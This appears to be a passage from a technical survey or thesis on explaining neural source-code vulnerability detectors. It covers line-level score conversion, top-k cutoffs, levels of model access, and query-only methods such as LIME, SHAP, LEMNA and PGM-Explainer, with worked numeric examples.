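Whatever the cause, an engineer gains nothing from a highlighted function header. The correction in *Hunting for Truth* divides each node's score by the number of lines the node spans. Suppose a function node spans nine lines and scores 0.9, a loop node spans four of these lines and scores 0.6, and one statement inside the loop scores 0.5:

| Lines | Uncorrected total | Corrected total |
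|---|---|---|
| The statement (1 line) | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Rest of the loop (3 lines) | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Elsewhere (5 lines) | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Both columns rank the lines in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ. An engineer who divides each score by the highest and marks every line above 0.5 would mark the whole loop using the uncorrected scores, since 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, but only the statement using the corrected ones.

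The corrected line scores also add up to 2.0, the sum of the three node scores. The uncorrected scores add up to 11 because the walk counts the function's score nine times and the loop's score four times. The correction therefore preserves completeness if the explanation method has it.

The function node adds the same amount to all nine lines, so it cannot change their order, but nodes in the middle of the tree can. If a statement outside the loop scores 0.55, its uncorrected total of 1.45 puts it fifth, behind every line of the loop. Its corrected total of 0.65 puts it second.

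Dividing a node's score among the lines it spans makes the result depend on how the programmer laid out the code. A function call that scores 0.6 adds 0.6 to its line if it fits on one line, but only 0.2 to each line if it is spread over three. The division also doesn't correct for some lines containing more nodes than others. In the libxml2 listing, line 23 (size = xmlStrlen(cur)) has four nodes in a typical syntax tree, and the reallocation on line 26 has about a dozen. If the heatmap gave each of these nodes the same score of 0.1, line 26 would still get about 1.2 and line 23 only 0.4.

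### Negative scores and scaling

Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 puts lines with negative scores at the bottom of the ranking. Ganz and colleagues justify this by reading such a line as a sign that the code is not vulnerable. If a size check scores −0.8, a copy 0.5 and a declaration 0.1, rescaling ranks the copy first, which suits an engineer looking for the flaw. Ranking by absolute value puts the check first, which suits a developer who wants to know what the detector depends on.

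The 2021 study kept zero in its place when it measured how many nodes had scores close to zero. If a heatmap has both positive and negative scores, with highest score a and lowest score b, the study maps each score x to

(a − b)·x / ((a + b)·x − 2ab)

This maps a to 1, b to −1 and 0 to 0. For example, scores of −0.5, 0 and 1 become −1, 0 and 1. A reader can now see which nodes had no influence, but the negative score looks as strong as the positive one, although it was half as large in magnitude.

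### The cut to the top lines

A heatmap with a score for every line is still too much to read, so researchers keep only the highest scores. In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz and colleagues keep the ten highest-scoring lines per function, a small and constant number, because every additional line means more manual work. Fu and Tantithamthavorn also evaluate LineVul on its top ten lines, because analysts may ignore anything further down. The 2021 study kept the 10% most relevant nodes when it extracted a readable part of the graph.

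These two cuts can mark very different amounts of code. The median graph in the ReVeal data has 333 nodes, so 10% is 33 nodes, which could all belong to three lines or be spread over thirty. Ten lines is only 5% of a 200-line function, but xmlStrlen has just nine lines, so the cut marks all of them whatever their scores. The vulnerable version of xmlStrncat has 19 non-blank lines, so any two methods that mark ten lines each must share at least one, and two random selections would share about five.

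For the libxml2 bug, Ganz and colleagues discuss only one or two lines per method, so the three methods can easily disagree on every line. With ten lines per method, the same heatmaps would overlap.

The cut can also decide how large one method's lead over another appears. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* reports accuracy for every cut from one to ten statements:

| Statements kept | Attention | Gradients |
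|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Gradients are ahead by almost a fifth with two statements, but the two methods are level with five, the default. GNNExplainer's lead over attention varies between 12.3% and 400%, depending on the cutoff. The 400% lead is relative to an accuracy of only 0.01, so it reflects a small absolute gain.

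### Comparing methods through their conversions

When two explanation methods convert their scores to lines of code in different ways, their results may differ because of the methods or because of the conversions. Fu and Tantithamthavorn show a function whose ninth line declares a variable with the wrong type. IVDetect, which uses GNNExplainer, marks lines 5, 7, 8 and 9, while LineVul marks only line 9. They present this as evidence that attention is finer-grained. But part of the difference arises because they compare a set of statements from IVDetect with the top of LineVul's ranking. GNNExplainer's edge scores could also be used to rank lines, and line 9 might or might not come first.

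The results in *Hunting for Truth* have the same ambiguity. GNNExplainer's scores pass through the harmonic mean and GradCAM's do not, so the gap between the two methods includes the effect of that formula. The paper also contradicts the 2021 study on how well graph-specific methods perform. Ganz and colleagues attribute this to their new standard of comparison, which uses crashes instead of the detector's own output. But they also changed the cutoff from a share of the nodes to ten lines, and only a test that varied one without the other would show how much each contributed.

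Such a test can take little work. Pintore and colleagues repeated their evaluation with absolute values in place of signed scores and got very similar results. These results were averages over many functions of how well the line scores matched the known vulnerable lines, so individual heatmaps may still have changed. Two of their four sets of scores could not have changed, because they came from attention weights, which are never negative.

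## Black-box and white-box access to the model

Researchers call an explanation method white-box if it needs access to the model's internals, such as its weights, and black-box if it needs only the model's answers. Anyone can download LineVul and read its weights, while a customer of a hosted detector gets only its answers. The two labels leave out several levels of access in between, and people easily confuse them with other properties of a method.

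### The definitions

Warnecke and colleagues define a black-box method as one that assumes no knowledge of the neural network or its parameters. Such a method approximates the network's function and derives the relevance scores from the approximation. A white-box method assumes knowledge of all the parameters and computes the scores directly on the network's structure. Ganz and colleagues define the terms in nearly the same way: black-box methods require no knowledge of the model, and white-box methods have access to its weights.

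Both definitions contrast no access with full access, so neither covers access to gradients but not weights. In their test procedure, Ganz and colleagues specify that for a white-box method, the model returns its weights, gradients and log-probabilities in addition to its decision. By this list, a method that needs gradients is white-box, even if it doesn't use the weights. They give GNNExplainer as an example of a black-box method, which is correct only if it doesn't need gradients.

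Including log-probabilities in the list is odd because the detector f already outputs P(vuln | x), and anyone can take its logarithm. It makes sense only if the detector normally returns just a binary decision, and Ganz and colleagues write elsewhere that learning-based detectors do. The difference matters in practice because some methods need a probability.

### A ladder of access

It is more precise to ask what a method receives from the model:

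| Access | What the user receives | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "Vulnerable" | Anchors |
| Class probabilities | 0.93 | LIME |
| Gradients | A rate of change for every input | Integrated gradients |
| Activations and weights | The numbers inside the network | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

The first two rows are query-only access, and the last two are white-box.

*Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024) describes Anchors, a method that explains a verdict with an if-then rule. Anchors looks for a condition that almost always preserves the label when the rest of the input changes. Suppose the three-statement detector, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x3), reports only whether its score reaches 0.5. "The code reads a length" is a good rule, because the detector flags all four samples with x1 = 1. "The code allocates a buffer" is a worse rule, because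 the detector labels the sample (0, 1, 0) clean.

LIME can also work with labels, but probabilities give it more information. If deleting a line lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.60, the label stays the same, and only the change in probability shows that the line mattered.

Integrated gradients needs no changes to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it takes 20 to 300 calls to the standard gradient operation. A company could in principle offer this operation as a service while keeping the weights secret. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs more access to the model, because it multiplies each unit's activation by the weight of each outgoing connection.

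A user who has the weights and the code to run them can compute everything else in the table. Moving in the other direction is sometimes possible too. Warnecke describes a formula that attackers use to estimate gradients from probabilities:

∂f/∂x_j ≈ (f(x + βe_j) − f(x − βe_j)) / 2β

Here β is a small number and e_j is a vector that changes only input j. For the three-statement detector at (0.3, 0, 0) with β = 0.1, the two queries for x1 return 0.4 and 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, which is the true gradient. If the detector returns only labels, both queries return "clean" and the estimate is 0. The formula takes two queries per input dimension, so a single heatmap for VulDeePecker, which has 10,000 dimensions, would take 20,000 queries.

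The ladder covers only the model's outputs, but the inputs a user can submit also matter. The estimate above needs an input of 0.3, but a program cannot contain a fraction of a statement. Customers of a hosted detector that accepts source code cannot change individual numbers in a token's embedding. Even the version of LIME that Warnecke and colleagues describe sets entries of the input vector to zero. Someone who can submit only text has to delete or replace tokens instead, and a detector that builds a code graph may be unable to parse the result.

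### Four distinctions that resemble this one

Warnecke calls LIME and similar methods model-agnostic because they work for any model whose predictions are available, and he equates this with the black-box setting. But white-box methods can be general too. Plain gradients work on all three network types that Warnecke and colleagues study: multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation can handle many architectures but needs a propagation rule for every type of layer. Class activation mapping (CAM) is more restrictive because it requires a network that averages its feature maps just before the last layer, so using it on any other network means changing the architecture and retraining. Cai and Wunder (2023) point out in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* that a method based on backpropagation can't explain a decision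 tree without adjustments.

**Perturbation-based or gradient-based.** Perturbation-based methods change the input and observe the output, which sounds like the opposite of reading gradients. Cai and Wunder's method, GEEX, produces gradient-like heatmaps from queries alone. It adds random noise to the input many times and gives more weight to noise that leads to a high output. For normally distributed noise ε with standard deviation σ, the estimate from n queries is

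gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x + ε_i) · ε_i / σ²

GEEX averages these estimates along a path from a baseline to the input, just as integrated gradients does with true gradients. Its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) only in the limit of many samples. Cai and Wunder tested it on images, where an input with a little added noise is still valid. SmoothGrad is perturbation-based but still white-box, because it averages true gradients over noisy copies of the input.

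Ganz and colleagues call a method graph-specific if it accounts for the connections in the graph, and graph-agnostic otherwise. This distinction is separate from access, but their 2021 study makes the two easy to confuse. They chose white-box methods for the graph-agnostic group and described GNNExplainer, in the graph-specific group, as black-box. But the graph-specific group also contained Graph-LRP, which needs the network's internals because it passes relevance backwards through the network along walks in the graph. LIME is graph-agnostic and needs only queries. A graph-specific method can also work with queries alone, for example by deleting one edge at a time and recording the drop in probability.

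Some detectors come with their own explanation method, while other methods are applied to a finished detector. Ganz and colleagues call the built-in methods model-integrated and give LineVul and VulDeeLocator as examples. In mVulPreter, the detector and its explanation method are so tightly coupled that Cao and colleagues used the official implementation to produce the explanations. Methods applied afterwards can still be white-box. Integrated gradients, for example, works on a finished detector but needs its gradients. PGExplainer is also applied to a finished detector, although it first trains its own explanation network.

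It can also be unclear whose access to the model makes an integrated method black-box or white-box. Suppose a company hosts LineVul and returns line scores with every verdict. The scores come from attention weights inside the network, so the method is white-box, but the customer gets a heatmap from one query without seeing the weights. Ganz and colleagues likewise treat such a detector as an interface around a model and an explanation method.

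### Same function, same heatmap?

A method that reads a network's internals can still produce a heatmap that depends only on the function the network computes. Such a method satisfies implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. If a method violates this requirement, its heatmaps also depend on how the network implements the function.

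With the same random seed, a query-only method returns identical heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function, because the networks give the same answer to every query. Plain gradients are also identical, because a gradient depends only on the function, and the chain rule gives the same result whatever intermediate steps the network uses. Integrated gradients adds up gradients, so its heatmaps are identical too.

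Layer-wise relevance propagation fails, and Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

N1 = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

N2 = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If x1 is at least 1, ReLU(x1) − 1 equals ReLU(x1 − 1), so the networks give the same output. If x1 is below 1, both output 0. They therefore compute the same function; for example, both output 1 at x1 = 3, x2 = 1.

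Layer-wise relevance propagation divides this output among the units that feed into it, in proportion to activation times weight. In N1, the contributions are 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, which add up to 2, so the shares are 3/2 = 1.5 and −1/2 = −0.5. The constant −1 gets no share. In N2, the first unit has already subtracted the 1, so the contributions are 2 and −1. These add up to 1, so the shares are also 2 and −1.

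Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives both networks the same scores. Each network's output stays at 0 for the first half of the path, then rises with a gradient of 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. The scores are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for x1 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for x2.

| Method | Scores for N1 | Scores for N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

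Every pair of scores adds up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. In this example the order of the inputs is the same for both networks, but the evidence against the prediction looks twice as strong in N2.

DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline, fails for similar reasons. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP pass. SHAP, which is related to LIME, weights the altered copies so that the scores approximate a fair division of credit.

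Explanation methods differ in whether they need access to the model's internals and whether their heatmaps depend on those internals. Only three combinations are possible, because a heatmap can't depend on internals the method has no access to. LIME needs no access, and its heatmap depends only on the function the model computes. Integrated gradients needs gradients, but its heatmap also depends only on that function. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs the internals, and its heatmap can differ between models that compute the same function.

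Gradients pass the test, but they can still differ between detectors that agree on every real program. For example, min(1, x1² + x3²) agrees with the three-statement detector on all eight possible code samples because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. At (0, 1, 0), however, the gradient for x1 is 1 in the three-statement detector and 0 in the squared version. A query-only method that submits only real programs gets the same outputs from both detectors, so it gives them the same heatmap.

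Some dependence on the weights can also be useful. A developer debugging one particular network may want to know how it reaches its output, and N1 and N2 reach theirs differently. But reading the weights does not guarantee a heatmap that reflects what the network has learned. Warnecke describes experiments in which other researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and found that some explanation methods gave unchanged results even for a fully random network.

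### Who has which access

The developer of a detector has full access to the model. Warnecke and colleagues note that stand-alone security tools often compute predictions and explanations within the same system, so the network is already available. A user who downloads the weights has the same access, as long as the code that builds the input is also available. Ganz and colleagues, for example, ran LineVul using its official code and published weights.

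An outside auditor of a proprietary detector usually gets only its outputs, unless the owner agrees to share more or the auditor reverse-engineers the product. The auditor therefore depends on the owner's honesty. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack on LIME and SHAP, which query the model with altered inputs. Because these inputs look unusual, the owner can detect them and send them to a different, harmless model. The auditor then gets a heatmap of the harmless model, while ordinary users still get outputs from the real one.

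Customers of a hosted model also have query-only access, and the provider has a reason to restrict them to it. Warnecke cites work showing that an attacker who receives explanations along with predictions can reconstruct the model's parameters.

General-purpose language models often do not provide even the probabilities. A customer can use such a model as a detector by asking whether a function is vulnerable and reading the log-probability of the answer "yes". A value of −0.105, for instance, means a probability of 0.90. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that models in the GPT-5 series return when log-probabilities are requested: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user switched reasoning off to get log-probabilities as a measure of confidence in classification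 labels, but the log-probabilities were missing again when the user asked for answers in a fixed data format.

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* states that the supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenAI now recommends a reasoning model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the starting point for most reasoning work, so customers have to check whether their model returns probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility layer for OpenAI's software library ignores the log-probability setting, according to its 2025 documentation. Neither company's hosted interface gives customers gradients, activations or weights.

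A customer without log-probabilities can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly, if the answers vary. If 90 of 100 answers are "yes", the estimate is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. But Warnecke and colleagues used 500 altered copies for each LIME explanation, so asking about each copy 100 times would take 50,000 queries for one heatmap.

### Explaining a copy of the model

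Someone with query-only access can also train a copy of the model, called a surrogate, on the model's outputs and then apply a white-box method to the copy. This surrogate has to imitate the model everywhere, whereas the simple surrogate that LIME fits only has to match the model near a single input.

Warnecke and colleagues trained surrogates of this kind for their Android and PDF malware detectors. The surrogates had one, two or three layers of 200 units, and layer-wise relevance propagation produced all the heatmaps. The overlap between the surrogates' top ten features and the original's was about 0.7 for Android and 0.55 for PDF. Two random selections of ten from the PDF detector's 135 features would share fewer than one on average, so the surrogates clearly captured something about the original. Still, three to five of the features in a surrogate's top ten would not be in the original's.

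The Android surrogates agreed with each other more than with the original (about 0.85 versus 0.7). Similar heatmaps across several surrogates are therefore weak evidence that those heatmaps match the original's.

Warnecke and colleagues conclude that explanations from surrogates are better than those from black-box methods, because the surrogates' top features overlap more with the original model's than the top features of different explanation methods overlap with each other. This comparison favours surrogates, because the surrogate and the original are both explained with layer-wise relevance propagation, whereas LIME would produce different scores even on the original. Layer-wise relevance propagation may also have made the surrogates look worse than they are, because it can give different heatmaps to networks that compute the same function. Even a surrogate that computes exactly the same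 function as the original might therefore not have reached an overlap of 1. Repeating the experiment with integrated gradients would remove this source of disagreement.

The whole procedure only queries the original model. If two detectors give the same answers, and the training data and random seed are the same, they lead to the same surrogate and therefore to the same heatmap.

Warnecke and colleagues did not test surrogates on VulDeePecker or any other source-code detector, and they assume an unlimited number of queries. Their malware detectors work on fixed lists of features, such as the permissions an app requests, and the surrogates received these features in the same form. A customer who trains a surrogate of a hosted code detector may not know whether the detector reads tokens or a graph, or where it cuts off long functions. If the surrogate receives the last fifty lines of a function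 and the original detector did not, the surrogate's heatmap can highlight lines that did not affect the original detector's verdict.

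## Black-box methods that only query the model

A customer of a hosted detector can build a heatmap for one prediction without training a copy of the whole model. The customer submits altered versions of the flagged code, records the detector's output for each, and computes the heatmap's scores from those outputs. Query-only methods differ mainly in which versions they submit and how they combine the outputs.

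These methods all start by dividing the code sample into d parts, such as tokens or statements. A list of 0s and 1s, z = (z_1, …, z_d), describes one copy of the sample, where z_i = 1 keeps part i and z_i = 0 removes it. The detector's output for that copy is v(z), so v(1, …, 1) is the original output f(x).

The input (1, 1, 1) has only eight possible copies. The three-statement detector, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x3), outputs 0 for (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which contain no danger sign, and 1 for the other six.

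### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method removes each part in turn and records the drop in the output:

r_i = f(x) − f(x without part i)

A drop from 0.93 to 0.60, for example, gives a score of 0.33. The whole heatmap takes d + 1 queries. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) describes an earlier method that deletes statements in this way but combines the result with attention scores from inside the model.

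For the three-statement detector at (1, 1, 1), the heatmap is (0, 0, 0), because a danger sign always remains. Similarly, if a real function contains two unchecked copies and either is enough for the verdict, both score zero.

Removing parts in pairs would reveal this, but a 200-line function has 19,900 pairs of lines, and three redundant danger signs would require removing triples. Other methods therefore remove many randomly chosen parts at once and estimate each part's contribution from the results.

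### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a linear model g to the detector's outputs:

g(z) = w0 + w1·z1 + … + wd·zd

LIME draws random copies, queries the detector on each, and chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) · (v(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over all sampled copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to copies closer to the original. D is a copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how fast the influence falls with distance. The weights w1 to wd are the heatmap. To keep it readable, LIME first selects a few parts and then fits weights only for those.

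If all eight copies of the three-statement example count equally, each statement's weight is the average output with the statement minus the average output without it. The weight of x1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and x3 has the same weight. For x2, both averages are 0.75, so its weight is 0. The heatmap is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

The result changes if closer copies count more. With ordinary Euclidean distance, D² is the number of removed statements, so every removal multiplies a copy's influence by the same factor. The heatmap is (1/3, 0, 1/3) if that factor is one half and (1/11, 0, 1/11) if it is one tenth. As σ shrinks, LIME's scores approach the zeros that come from removing one statement at a time. The detector's outputs don't determine σ, so the user has to choose it.

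Switching parts of the input on and off also limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a prediction that no selection of image patches can explain. A similar problem arises in code when a size check comes after the copy instead of before it, because the flaw is the order of the two statements and deleting either one doesn't isolate that order.

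### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the parts of the code are the players and the detector's output is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to define SHAP. With F as the set of all d parts, the score of part i is

r_i = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

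where the sum runs over every set S of parts that does not contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The factor in square brackets is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The score is therefore the average rise in output when part i joins, over every order in which the parts could be added.

In the three-statement example, adding the read before the copy raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after the copy has no effect. The read comes before the copy in three of the six orders, so x1 scores 1/2. The other scores are 1/2 for x3 and 0 for x2.

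The exact calculation needs the outputs for all 2^d copies. KernelSHAP approximates it with a linear fit like LIME's, but with a different weighting:

π(z) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) )

Here k is the number of parts that remain and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten parts, a copy that keeps one or nine parts has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME instead gives the least weight to copies that keep the fewest parts.

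The formula gives infinite weight to the empty copy and the original. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP handles them as hard constraints, so the fitted model must match the detector's output on both. The scores therefore add up to f(x) minus the output for the empty copy. LIME has no such constraint. Its equally weighted fit for the three-statement detector has w0 = 1/4, so it predicts 1.25 for the original code, where the detector outputs 1.

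| Method | Scores at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Removing one statement at a time | 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME, influence falls to a tenth per removal | 0.09, 0, 0.09 |
| LIME, influence halves per removal | 0.33, 0, 0.33 |
| Linear fit, all eight copies equal | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Every method in the table used the same detector and the same kind of query, so the differences come only from how the methods weight the detector's outputs.

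### LEMNA and dependent features

A linear model adds up separate contributions, but the meaning of a token usually depends on its neighbours. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argue that LIME therefore explains recurrent networks poorly. Their method, LEMNA, fits a mixture of K linear models:

v(z) ≈ Σ α_k · (β_k · z + ε_k), for k = 1, …, K

The α_k are the shares of the K models, the β_k are their coefficients, and the ε_k are noise terms. A constraint called fused lasso keeps the coefficients of neighbouring parts close together:

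|β_k2 − β_k1| + … + |β_kd − β_k(d−1)| ≤ S

In a product review, this lets LEMNA mark the phrase "not worth the price" as a group instead of the single word "not".

LEMNA guesses the coefficients of several linear models, assigns each altered copy to one of them, refits each model to its copies, and repeats the last two steps until the results barely change. It then selects the model that best approximates the detector near the original input and ranks the parts by that model's coefficients. Guo and colleagues used 500 copies and six linear models to explain a network that finds where functions start in binary code.

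For that task they set S to 0.0001. Taken literally, this means no two coefficients within one linear model can differ by more than 0.0001, so the heatmap is almost flat and only the order of the scores is informative. Warnecke and colleagues found that LEMNA gave many VulDeePecker tokens high relevance, which they attribute to the fused lasso constraint.

Grouping can also give credit to an irrelevant part. With S = 0, a single linear model and all eight copies, the three-statement example gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The allocation gets a third of the credit because it is between the two danger signs.

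Without the constraint, two linear models can reproduce all eight outputs exactly in more than one way. One pair is x1 + x3 and the constant 1. Only the constant is correct at (1, 1, 1), and its heatmap is (0, 0, 0). Another pair is x1 and x3. Both are correct at (1, 1, 1), and their heatmaps are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A perfect fit to the detector therefore doesn't determine a unique heatmap, and the one LEMNA returns may depend on the initial guess.

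*Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (2021) searches for a small number of tokens that contribute significantly to a vulnerability detector's prediction, instead of scoring every token. It reports higher fidelity than existing methods, especially when features depend on each other.

### Empty and unstable heatmaps

Suppose LIME draws only the copies (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each keeps a danger sign, so the detector outputs 1 every time. The constant g(z) = 1 fits these outputs perfectly, so every statement gets a score of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the linear model fits the sampled copies, but that would not help here because the fit has no error.

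KernelSHAP fails differently on the same three copies. Its scores must add up to 1, because the output is 1 for the original and 0 for the empty copy. The best fit under this constraint is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The heatmap is no longer empty, but it assigns the allocation the same score as each of the two danger signs.

More copies solve the problem for three statements, but redundancy can grow faster than the number of queries. A function might have ten danger signs, any one of which triggers the verdict. If LIME removes each part with probability 1/2, only one copy in 1,024 loses all ten. With 500 copies, there is a 61% chance that no copy loses all ten, which leaves the heatmap empty. Otherwise, the heatmap usually depends on a single copy.

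Warnecke and colleagues observed this mechanism in malware detection. Ideally, about half of the altered copies change class, but they found that 5% can be enough. For one harmless Android app, SHAP returned only zeros. Removing features can make a malicious app look harmless, but rarely the reverse. KernelSHAP's constraint does not prevent an all-zero result. If the detector also classifies an app without any features as harmless, with about the same score, the constraint only requires the features' scores to add up to roughly zero.

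"Clean" verdicts on source code are hard to explain for the same reason. The code sample (0, 1, 0) scores 0, and so does every copy with parts deleted, because no deletion can add a danger sign. An exception is code that a detector labels clean because it contains a size check, since deleting the check could raise the score.

Small samples also make heatmaps unstable, so two runs of the same method can highlight different parts of the code. If LIME draws (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the model outputs 1, 1 and 0. The output drops only when the read is removed, so the heatmap is (1, 0, 0). If the next run draws (0, 1, 1) instead of (1, 1, 0), the heatmap is (0, 0, 1).

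Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise because it gives less weight to copies that are far from the original input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in the fitting, and measurements by Warnecke and colleagues on security models support this warning. Fixing the random seed makes the heatmap repeatable but does not ensure that it highlights the right code.

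### What it means to remove code

Unlike greying out a patch of a photograph, deleting a bracket from code makes the input invalid. Delta debugging, a related technique, provides evidence of how often deletion breaks code. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) describes it as removing pieces of a program for as long as the model's prediction stays the same, so it needs only the predicted label. For the three-statement detector, it would end with a single danger sign.

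Rabin and colleagues applied it to two models that predict the name of a Java method from its body. When they deleted one token at a time, only about 10% of the intermediate programs were valid. A version that removed whole branches of the syntax tree always produced valid programs, removed 20% more tokens and took half the time. *DRReduce* (2026) describes the same advantage of tree-based over text-based deletion.

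However, deleting code can introduce a new flaw even if the result still parses. Without `p = malloc(n);`, the three-line program at the start copies data to a pointer that was never assigned a value. A detector might rate this flaw as more dangerous than the original one. A method that removes one part at a time would then give the allocation a negative score, as if it were evidence of safety.

The model may also respond unpredictably to code unlike its training data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model at Facebook that predicts whether a code change will slow the software down. Replacing a return value with the nonsensical `await 5` can flip the model's prediction. An explanation based on that flip would single out the return value, although the likely cause is a call to a slower function elsewhere in the change.

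The method blanks out a few tokens and uses a masked language model, trained to fill gaps in code, to generate plausible replacements. When it renames an identifier, it renames every occurrence. In the Facebook example, replacing the slow call `genHandle` with `genSimple` changes the prediction, which shows that the prediction depended on that call. The method needs only predictions from the model it explains.

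Each kind of replacement answers a different question, as the last line of the three-line program shows:

| Change to `memcpy(p, src, 8);` | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the line | Does the verdict need a copy at all? |
| Overwrite its tokens with padding | How does the detector react to a gap? |
| Replace `8` with `n` | Does the verdict depend on the size? |
| Rename `src` everywhere | Does the verdict depend on a name? |

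Only replacing `8` with `n` repairs the overflow, because the copy then matches the size of the block. If the score doesn't change, the detector probably did not react to the mismatch. Deleting the line also removes the overflow, but it removes the call to `memcpy` as well, so either could cause a drop in the score. Padding keeps the other tokens in their places, which matters for a network that processes tokens in order, but it leaves a gap that doesn't occur in code written by programmers.

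SHAP's definition has the same difficulty. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the parts in S, averaged over what the missing parts could be. In practice, KernelSHAP usually fills in the missing parts independently of the rest, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on this choice. Independent filling can put a loop keyword where memcpy expects a pointer. A language model that takes the rest of the code into account would avoid this, but it might restore the missing token. If it puts `p` back into the call, the output doesn't change, and that query reveals nothing about `p`.

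### Code language models

Query-only methods suit commercial language models, because customers cannot inspect the models' internals. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts Shapley values to such models. Its method, FeatureSHAP, uses a parser to split a function into its declaration and top-level statements. It then removes these blocks in different combinations and queries the model on each result.

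Dividing the input into fewer, larger parts makes the calculation feasible. An input of 200 tokens has 2^200 possible copies, but if the tokens form eight blocks, there are only 256. But the heatmap is coarser. A loop counts as one block, so FeatureSHAP cannot show which statement inside it mattered.

The models in the study write text or code instead of returning a probability, so FeatureSHAP uses the similarity between the new output and the original one as v(z). *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) questions whether Shapley values have a well-founded theory for open-ended text. This concern matters less for a vulnerability detector, because its output is a single number that can serve as v(z) directly. Vitale and colleagues tested code generation and summarisation, not vulnerability detection.

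The main test of FeatureSHAP inserted nonsense sentences into the input, kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, and checked that the sentences scored close to zero. FeatureSHAP passed on both open models and a closed one, GPT-4.1-nano. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that an addition is irrelevant. Adding the copy to (1, 1, 0) leaves the three-statement detector's output at 1, yet the copy's Shapley value is 1/2. A sentence about zebras in caves is unlikely to be redundant in this way, so the test is reasonable for nonsense but would be misleading for realistic code.

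### Query-only explanations for graph detectors

For graph networks, Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, set a strict rule: the method may query the model as often as it likes, but it may not use backpropagation or any other operation based on the model's parameters. To explain the verdict on a whole graph, PGM-Explainer proceeds as follows:

1. It picks random nodes and replaces their features with the average over all nodes. The edges stay as they are.
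2. It queries the model and records whether the prediction changed significantly.
3. After many repetitions, it looks for nodes whose alteration is statistically linked to a changed prediction.
4. It fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, to the remaining nodes and the prediction.

In the three-statement detector, if each statement is a node and altered nodes are set to zero instead of the average, the prediction changes only when both danger signs are altered. A Bayesian network can represent this by setting the probability of a change to 1 if both are altered and 0 otherwise. Converting the network into a heatmap would lose this most useful part, because a heatmap has only one score per statement.

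PGM-Explainer doesn't use the model's internals to explain a prediction for a whole graph. To explain a prediction for a single node, it uses the model's number of layers to determine which neighbours could affect the prediction. In both cases, the user must be able to submit a graph with altered node features, which a service that accepts only source code doesn't allow.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which searches for the connected part of the graph with the highest Shapley value, treating that part as a single player. Yuan and colleagues state that SubgraphX needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but it also uses the model's number of layers, L. Information travels only L edges, so SubgraphX can leave more distant nodes out of the calculation.

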